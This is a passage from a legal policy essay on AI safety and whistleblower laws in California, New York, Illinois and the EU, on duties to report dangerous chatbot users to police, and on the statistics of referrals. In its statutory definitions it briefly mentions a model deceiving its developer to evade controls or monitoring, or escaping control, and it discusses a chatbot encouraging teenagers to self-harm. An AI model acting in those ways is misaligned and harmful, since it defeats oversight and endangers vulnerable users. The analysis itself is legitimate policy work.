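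This reply is strongest when harm to the public will lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for the company. It is weaker for misuse of AI models, because an attacker may have used several products and the company may never learn of its part in the harm. Even if an attack hurts many people, an AI company's shareholders have lost nothing and have no oversight claim if nobody can trace the attack to the company.

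## What AI safety and whistleblower statutes require

A statute can require a company to address a danger whether or not its shareholders stand to lose money. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has its own. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so the three states have in effect set a national standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The New York and Illinois laws take most of their definitions from California's.

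### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

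SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reviews safeguards before deployment. The company mostly decides what the framework says, but must then follow it. It can be penalized for breaking a rule it published, and a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is based on that provision.

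SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But nothing in SB 53 requires these documents to mention that a tester objected to a release, so a company could accurately summarize the test results and leave out the testers' advice to wait.

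Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

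Developers must report critical safety incidents, which SB 53 defines as any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

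SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest developer that the law counts as large takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

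### SB 53's protection for staff and its anonymous channel

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons clearly qualifies. A billing engineer who overhears the test results does not, and neither does an independent contractor. A reviewer who reads users' chats about guns may not qualify either, because an ordinary shooting isn't a critical safety incident.

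SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosure if she has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can take it to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include reporters or the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports to that office.

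If a company retaliates against an employee for a disclosure that SB 53 protects, she can sue. If she was fired, she has to show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This burden of proof would help someone in the position of the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, but her child-safety concerns probably fell outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

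Large developers must also provide a channel through which covered employees can report these dangers and violations anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

The quarterly briefing matters for the duty of oversight because managers can't choose which of these reports the directors see. Letting managers choose was the weakness that Vice Chancellor Cook asked about at the Blue Bell trial. Directors who have received a report also can't claim later that they weren't told.

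But the briefing covers only reports made through the anonymous channel. If a tester emails her manager that a model is dangerous, SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the board, though the directors would have to receive the same warning within a quarter if she submitted it anonymously. Even that may be too late, because a company can release a model and sell it for two months before the next briefing.

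### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and requires similar frameworks and release reports. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later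 one.

New York's reporting period also starts earlier. In California, a company has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, and it might argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York's period starts when the company learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If an engineer's email on Monday morning contains those facts, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if her manager thinks she is wrong and closes the case.

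The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is fairly generous.

### Illinois's SB 315 and its audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as using the same core template as the other two states' laws. OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

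Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028, to publish a framework. The act combines New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties with California's rules for covered employees, including the anonymous channel and the quarterly briefing. Covered employees can also report their concerns to the state's emergency management agency.

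From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the rules on frameworks and release reports. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the rules and the reason for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry them out. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

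An auditor could catch some overrides. Suppose a framework requires a safety board to review every model before release, and the company skips the review, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India. An auditor who compares the board's minutes with the release dates would notice and have to report it. But an override that the framework allows is not a deviation, so an auditor might see the testers' objection and have no duty to mention it. The audit also doesn't cover the whistleblower rules, which are in a different section of the law. And because the company chooses and pays the auditor, one who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

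### The EU's AI Act and Whistleblower Directive

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep documentation, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

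Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

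Under the Act, a serious incident includes the death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report incidents without "undue delay". Companies that sign have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. They also write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model they release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still obey the Act.

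The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report potential breaches of EU law, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities, and in some circumstances to the public. The AI Office opened a tool for secure reports in November 2025, but the Directive did not cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2, 2026. Someone who used the tool before then may have had no protection unless another law applied.

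| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Model duties from August 2025; enforcement and whistleblower cover from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
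| What the company must write | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus an ownership statement | The same, plus an ownership statement and a yearly outside audit | Technical documentation and risk assessments; framework and model reports under the code |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
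| Who may report a concern, and to whom | Risk staff, to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can act | No rule of its own; general state law applies | As in California, plus the emergency agency; general state law covers other staff | Workers, contractors and others, to the employer or authorities |
| Maximum penalty for the company | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

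### Three invented warnings

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen that could kill thousands. She recommends a delay, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. The danger counts as a catastrophic risk under all three states' laws, unless the information the model provides is already publicly available in much the same form. In California, the company must publish a summary of its assessment's findings, and the law protects the tester if she reports the danger to the attorney general.

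Even so, the company doesn't have to report a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt yet. The release is also legal under SB 53 if the company's framework allows the chief executive to accept the remaining risk, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The state laws make such an override harder to hide but don't forbid it. In the EU, the Commission can go further and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

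In the second case, a reviewer reads messages in which a user plans to shoot people at his school, and her superior decides not to call the police. This warning falls outside the catastrophe thresholds. The Tumbler Ridge attack, for example, killed and injured fewer than 50 people. Lowering the number would not bring the case within the definition. Even if a man with a rifle shot 100 people, the attack would not qualify, because it would not involve a chemical or biological weapon, a model acting without human oversight, or a model that has escaped control.

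The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. A user's plan to shoot people isn't one, so the rule doesn't require the company to warn the police about it. In Europe, a death that a chatbot indirectly led to could be a serious incident, but the company would report it only afterwards. Other laws, such as Canada's Bill C-34, are aimed at dangerous users.

Finally, suppose a staff psychologist warns that a chatbot is encouraging depressed teenagers to hurt themselves, and over a year 200 of them are hospitalized. That is four times the threshold, but each teenager was injured in a separate incident, and the laws don't combine injuries across incidents. Encouraging self-harm also isn't one of the model behaviors the laws list.

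A lawyer might still argue that the developer had lost control of the chatbot, since a loss-of-control incident requires only one injury and the state laws don't define "loss of control". The company would reply that this was an ordinary product failure, and it would probably win.

Other laws deal with chatbots and children more directly. California has a separate statute on companion chatbots, and New York's *General Business Law* has an article on AI companion models. In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed by Didech, would require large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans. It would also create a mechanism for reporting safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, so a psychologist in Paris might be able to report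 a breach of the AI Act with the Directive's protection.

### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a suspected violation. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law or regulation. Federal protections for reporting financial irregularities might also help AI staff, as Transformer points out, but only if they can present their concern as a financial irregularity. Neither offers much protection to an employee who thinks her company is about to do something dangerous but legal.

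SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting risk staff who warn of a catastrophe. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose. Without those provisions, the reviewer and the psychologist in the examples above would probably have no whistleblower protection in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, unless they could identify a law the company was breaking.

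The gap is much smaller in the other two states. SB 315 reprints part of Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who tells a government agency, supervisor, officer or board member about an employer's practice that she believes in good faith poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's general law similarly covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The psychologist would therefore probably be better protected in Illinois or New York than in California. The reviewer's case is harder because the danger comes from a user, so she would have to argue that the company's policy on referrals is itself dangerous.

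Extending the Illinois rule to every AI company in the country would have drawbacks. Transformer says executives are right to fear that their companies could become unmanageable, or that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

The worry about trade secrets is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but the American laws described here mostly protect disclosures to officials and managers. California and Illinois also exempt covered employees' reports from public-records requests. Officials can still leak secrets, and an employee might copy far more than her complaint needs. But a warning that stays inside the company reveals no secrets to outsiders, yet SB 53 applies the same narrow test whether a tester tells her boss or the attorney general.

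The worry about management is more serious. Almost any release of a powerful model poses some danger that an employee sincerely considers substantial. If 300 employees object to a launch and one is later fired for poor work, he can claim retaliation, and under a rule like California's the company might need clear and convincing evidence to rebut him. Executives might respond by telling fewer people about risks, which would lead to fewer warnings.

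A chief executive can still reject a protected employee's warning, as long as she doesn't punish the employee for giving it. Since 2022 in New York and 2025 in Illinois, the law has protected warnings about dangers that break no law, so researchers could check whether companies there have become harder to run. The case for broadly protecting internal warnings looks strong, and stronger than the case for protecting external ones as broadly.

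### The federal whistleblower bill and the threat to state laws

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect people who report a breach of federal law involving AI. It would also protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The second category comes close to describing a company that overrides an internal warning about a serious danger, and it requires no minimum number of deaths.

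According to AIWI, the bill would make restrictive nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against such reports. Whistleblowers could take their claims to federal court instead of private arbitration and win double back pay and legal fees. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protections based on public health might still not cover more exotic risks, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

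AIWI describes the bill as still moving through Congress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on August 3, shows only one AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections. If the bill hasn't passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

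Congress could also override the state laws. In 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a five-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. An attempt to block state AI laws through a defense bill failed later that year. President Trump issued an executive order against these laws in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override the state laws by the end of the year, according to Proskauer (2026).

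Two federal drafts followed. One, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the Senate draft, the government could overrule a chief executive who released a model against the advice of the company's testers, which none of the three state laws allows.

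Neither draft is known to have become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterm elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. If that standard replaced SB 53 and had no whistleblower section, California's risk staff could lose their protection for warnings about catastrophes. The general whistleblower laws in Illinois and New York would probably survive, because they apply to every industry.

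## Duties to report a dangerous user to the police

The American AI statutes don't require a company to tell the police about a user who is planning an ordinary shooting, and older law mostly doesn't either. Under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, someone who learns of a planned attack usually has no duty to warn the victim or stop the attacker. For example, a bus passenger who overhears a man planning a murder generally doesn't have to tell anyone.

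### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The most important exception for AI companies comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court of California. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

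According to the complaint by Tarasoff's parents, Moore's superior overrode his attempt to have Poddar confined. Moore and two colleagues had decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, who ran the psychiatry department, then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered that Moore's notes be destroyed and that nobody take steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

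The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The police had no such relationship with Poddar, so they did not owe Tarasoff this duty.

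The ruling let her parents sue only over the failure to warn, and it did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent. The parents could not sue over Powelson's refusal to confine Poddar, because the law gave public employees immunity for that kind of decision. Moore had already told the police, but the court did not treat that as the end of his duty.

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that only permit it. California's current statute lets therapists satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

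### Does an AI company stand where the therapist stood?

One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs relies on Tarasoff against OpenAI. The full argument has five premises:

1. Anyone in a special relationship with a dangerous person must use reasonable care to protect the people whom that person foreseeably endangers.
2. An AI company has such a relationship with a user whose conversations it stores, screens and reviews.
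3. The company knew, or should have known, that the user posed a serious danger of violence.
4. The people who got hurt were foreseeable victims.
5. Reasonable care required telling the police.

If all five are true, the company was negligent. To win damages, the victims must also show that its silence helped cause their injuries.

California courts accept the general rule about special relationships, but it is unclear whether a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users. A therapist takes on patients individually, treats them, and can start the process of confining them. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI's employees will never know anything about most of them.

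OpenAI's objection that it has no psychotherapist's license seems weaker. The Tarasoff court relied partly on cases involving hospitals and doctors who failed to warn families of contagious diseases. Its reasoning depended on the relationship and the danger. But all those defendants were caring for a patient, and a company that sells access to software usually isn't. The relationship looks closer once staff have opened a user's file, discussed it and banned her.

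OpenAI may also find it awkward to reject the comparison with therapists altogether. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports that the company's founder suggested conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as conversations with a therapist. Ryan Calo, the lab's co-director, replied that this confidentiality may not hold when harm is pending. Lior adds that AI companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with the companies' other obligations.

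The therapists' professional associations told the Tarasoff court that predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court answered that it expected only ordinary professional skill, and that an error visible in hindsight would not prove negligence. It added that the objection didn't apply because these therapists allegedly had predicted the killing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs likewise allege that OpenAI's investigators predicted the violence.

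What a company should have known is harder to determine when nobody there reached a conclusion about the user. A court can consult professional standards for therapists, but content reviewers have none. Lior describes a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with the company's Gemini chatbot. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks. A jury might think 38 flags should have led someone to review the account, but a software flag is much weaker evidence of knowledge than a psychologist's diagnosis.

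Foreseeability depends on whom the user threatened. Poddar's victim was identifiable, whereas a user who writes about shooting "people" may have no particular target. Some courts ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link to a particular victim. An unnamed target matters less if the remedy is to call the police, who need the user's identity more than the potential victims'. But a plaintiff still has to show that the company owed her a duty.

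A victim can avoid the question of a special relationship by suing over the company's own conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, covers a stalking victim's claim against OpenAI for negligent entrustment, which normally means supplying something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it. This theory gives a company a reason to ban a dangerous user, as OpenAI had already done with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, but no obvious reason to call the police.

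The Tarasoff argument is fairly strong where trained staff concluded that a particular user was likely to attack someone, and weak where only software had flagged the user. Even in the strong cases, a judge would have to extend a rule about psychotherapy to a consumer product.

### What American statutes permit and require

Two federal statutes cover what online companies may or must disclose. The Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI cited when it tried to keep the shooter's chats sealed, limits disclosure but makes an exception for emergencies. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, explain that a provider may, but does not have to, give information to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

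Congress wrote the act for services such as email, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. If it does, a company that reports a user who might attack someone next year could have trouble showing that the threat was an emergency. Another exception, however, lets the company give police contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold resembles the emergency exception and may have been drafted with it in mind. If the act doesn't apply, OpenAI had more freedom to contact the police in June 2025 than that threshold suggests.

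The other statute requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whether or not anyone is in imminent danger. Providers do not have to search for such material. Congress could write a similar rule for planned violence, but reviewers would find it harder to apply because an illegal image is usually recognizable, while a paragraph about a shooting could be a plan, a joke or part of a novel.

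### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU imposes a broader duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting provider to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen, so the threat need not be imminent. If the provider can't tell which member state is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established or Europol, the EU's police agency. Fines under the act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

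The reporting duty in the EU's Digital Services Act covers chatbots only if they count as "hosting", which the act defines as storing information provided by a user at the user's request. The EU adopted the act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text does not mention chatbots. A regulator could argue that ChatGPT hosts the conversations and files it saves in a user's account. OpenAI could answer that the user asked for a reply, and that storage is incidental to providing one. Arguing that the chats are private would not help OpenAI much, because hosting includes private cloud storage.

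No EU court is known to have decided the point. The regulator's reading seems to fit saved histories and uploaded files, which users can return to later, somewhat better than conversations the company deletes when they end. Even then, Article 18 applies only once the provider is aware of the information, and the act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users. If Article 18 does apply and a reviewer in Dublin suspects that a user in Lyon is likely to shoot someone, the company must report that suspicion, even if its own policy is to close the case.

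### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The part of the bill on chatbots doesn't require referrals to the police.

Under the chatbot part, if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The same rule applies to suicide and self-harm. This might help someone in distress, but a determined attacker can close the window, and nobody else would have to be told.

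Each operator would also submit a digital safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe "the criteria and processes, if any" that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The words "if any" mean that a company without criteria could comply by saying so. The operator must also tell the Commission how many times it notified the police, which forces it notified and in what circumstances. It must publish the plan, but without those circumstances or anything that could prejudice an investigation.

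These figures would show how often a company calls the police, but not how often its staff recommended a call and someone refused. The government could probably require companies to report the number of refusals, because the bill allows regulations to add information to the plans. Another clause allows regulations on how operators must "address situations" in which a user expresses an intention to kill. That wording may be broad enough for a duty to notify the police, although a court might expect Parliament to create such a duty more explicitly.

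A company that breaks these rules could pay a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The law firm also notes that the bill doesn't require operators to search proactively for harmful content.

Bill C-34 is not yet law. After debate in October, the House of Commons sent the bill to its heritage committee. As of December 5, 2026, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the argument is about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The Liberal government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

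The new regulator would also take time to set up. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative member who said the government estimated 12 to 18 months or more. If the bill passes in 2027, the first safety plans may not appear until 2028.

Canada could still adopt a stricter rule. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general has asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

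### Why most referrals would be wrong

People planning an attack are so rare that most of the people whom even careful screening picks out will be harmless. Suppose a company's software flags 100,000 accounts in a year, and 10 of them belong to people planning an attack. If reviewers refer 80% of those planners and 1% of everyone else to the police, the police receive 8 reports about planners and about 1,000 about harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the referrals are correct.

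The table shows how the result changes if the company alters its screening.

| Screening of 100,000 flagged accounts | Planners referred (of 10) | Others referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of planners, wrongly refers 1% of others | 8 | 1,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Catches every planner, still wrongly refers 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| Fear of fines: catches 90%, wrongly refers 3% | 9 | 3,000 | 1 in 334 |
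| First row plus a second review that clears 95% of the others and 10% of the planners | About 7 | 50 | About 1 in 8 |

Clearing harmless people helps far more than getting better at spotting planners, which makes little difference because there are only 10 to find. The second review spares about 950 people a police inquiry but misses, on average, slightly less than one more planner. A heavy penalty for missed attacks encourages the company to report more people. In the third row, catching one more planner means 2,000 more false referrals.

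The second review would work this well only if it used information the first reviewers lacked, because two people who read the same violent short story may make the same mistake. The police can check whether a user owns guns or has threatened someone before, which a company usually can't.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab opposes a reporting duty because companies see only fragments of a user's life. He notes that the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew far more about the shooter than OpenAI did. But the police apparently didn't know what she had told ChatGPT, and OpenAI didn't know about the guns in her home. A referral would have let the police consider both.

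One correct referral in 126 may also be good enough if the police respond gently. If the police stopped half of the 8 planners, they would make about 250 inquiries for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that many polite visits to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept armed raids.

### Evidence from therapists, banks and child-safety reports

Therapists' duty to warn may have increased homicides instead of preventing them. American states adopted this duty, known as the Tarasoff rule, at different times and in different forms. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that made warnings mandatory with changes elsewhere, adjusting for lasting differences between states. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. His explanation was that violent patients avoid therapy or conceal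 their thoughts when they know that a therapist may report them, and that therapists may avoid treating them.

That estimate seems too large for the explanation. A 5% rise would mean that, without a mandatory rule, therapy or franker conversation would have prevented about one in 21 of the killings that happened under it, and most killers are probably not about to see a therapist. States also did not adopt the rules at random, and homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for other reasons, such as the crack trade, which affected some states more than others. The study is a good reason to doubt that the duty saved many lives, but weaker evidence that it caused any deaths.

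The effect may not carry over to chatbots either. A patient who stops seeing a therapist loses professional treatment, but a would-be attacker who stops talking to a chatbot might lose some comfort or might lose help planning the attack.

Banks face a duty closer to the one proposed for AI companies, since they must report customers' suspicious transactions or risk a fine. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modeled how excessive fines lead banks to protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect. This makes it harder for investigators to tell which reports matter, and impossible if a bank reports everything. Takáts argued that American experience fitted the model, and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

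His evidence is weaker than his logic. An increase in reports doesn't show that the extra ones are useless, because investigators can search old reports when a name comes up again. Nobody knows how much money laundering the banks miss, so it is hard to say how many reports would be ideal. Bank reports go to a financial intelligence agency, and the customer usually doesn't hear about them. A false report of planned violence would do more damage if it sent officers to someone's home.

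The duty to report child sexual abuse material has also strained the authorities. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 Stanford study that found problems with the quality of reports and more reports than the police could handle, even though this material is much easier to identify than a planned attack.

Diab considers a triage agency modeled on Canada's financial intelligence agency, where trained threat assessors would decide which reports the police see. He thinks the agency would reduce over-reporting but would still depend on companies scanning private conversations. If the law let the agency check police and gun records, it could provide the kind of second review that the table shows makes the biggest difference.

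### The privacy case against a duty

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some will stop if they think the police may read what they write. Direct evidence about chatbots is scarce, but Cheon and colleagues cite studies showing that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might interest the government. A lonely user who writes about violent thoughts to get rid of them has more reason to be careful than someone reading Wikipedia.

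But users already face this risk, because companies voluntarily refer some users to the police. In September 2026, Florida police arrested a woman on a written-threats charge after Anthropic reported her for telling Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that none disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or promised to tell users afterwards. Only OpenAI clearly said that people review a case before it is referred. Companies may do more than they publish, but a statute with published criteria could leave users better informed.

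A duty could also encourage companies to search every conversation more aggressively. In the United States, a law that forced them to search could raise Fourth Amendment problems. The amendment restricts government searches, and courts may treat a company acting on the state's orders as its agent. Lior also worries that companies would do the opposite and stop monitoring, so that they never learn anything they must report. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, though a company that hired fewer reviewers might be hard to catch.

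Privacy advocates can reasonably object that a referral made to prevent violence may end in punishment for words alone. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws require the threat to reach another person, which a message to a chatbot may not do. They propose requiring a judge's approval before prosecutors use a referred chat to punish the user for the chat itself. The police could still act on the warning, so this rule would protect harmless people without giving up much prevention.

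The proposal would normally require an imminent threat to an identifiable target before a referral to the police. It would allow an exception when a conversation shows concrete preparations, such as buying a weapon or scouting a location, and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. This standard is more demanding than Article 18 but more flexible than a strict imminence rule. Whether it would have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025 depends on what she had written by then.

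Lawmakers could also limit the duty to cases in which trained reviewers have concluded that a threat is credible. This would avoid forcing companies to search for threats and would stop executives from overriding the reviewers' conclusion to protect the company's reputation. But it would also give companies a reason to tell reviewers not to record such conclusions.

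## Whether legal duties change deployment decisions

A law that makes companies publish, report or warn protects people only if some company acts differently because of it. Economists usually analyze this with the deterrence model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

### What a fine has to outweigh

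Applied to a product launch, a duty changes the decision when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company pays a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains by launching now instead of waiting.

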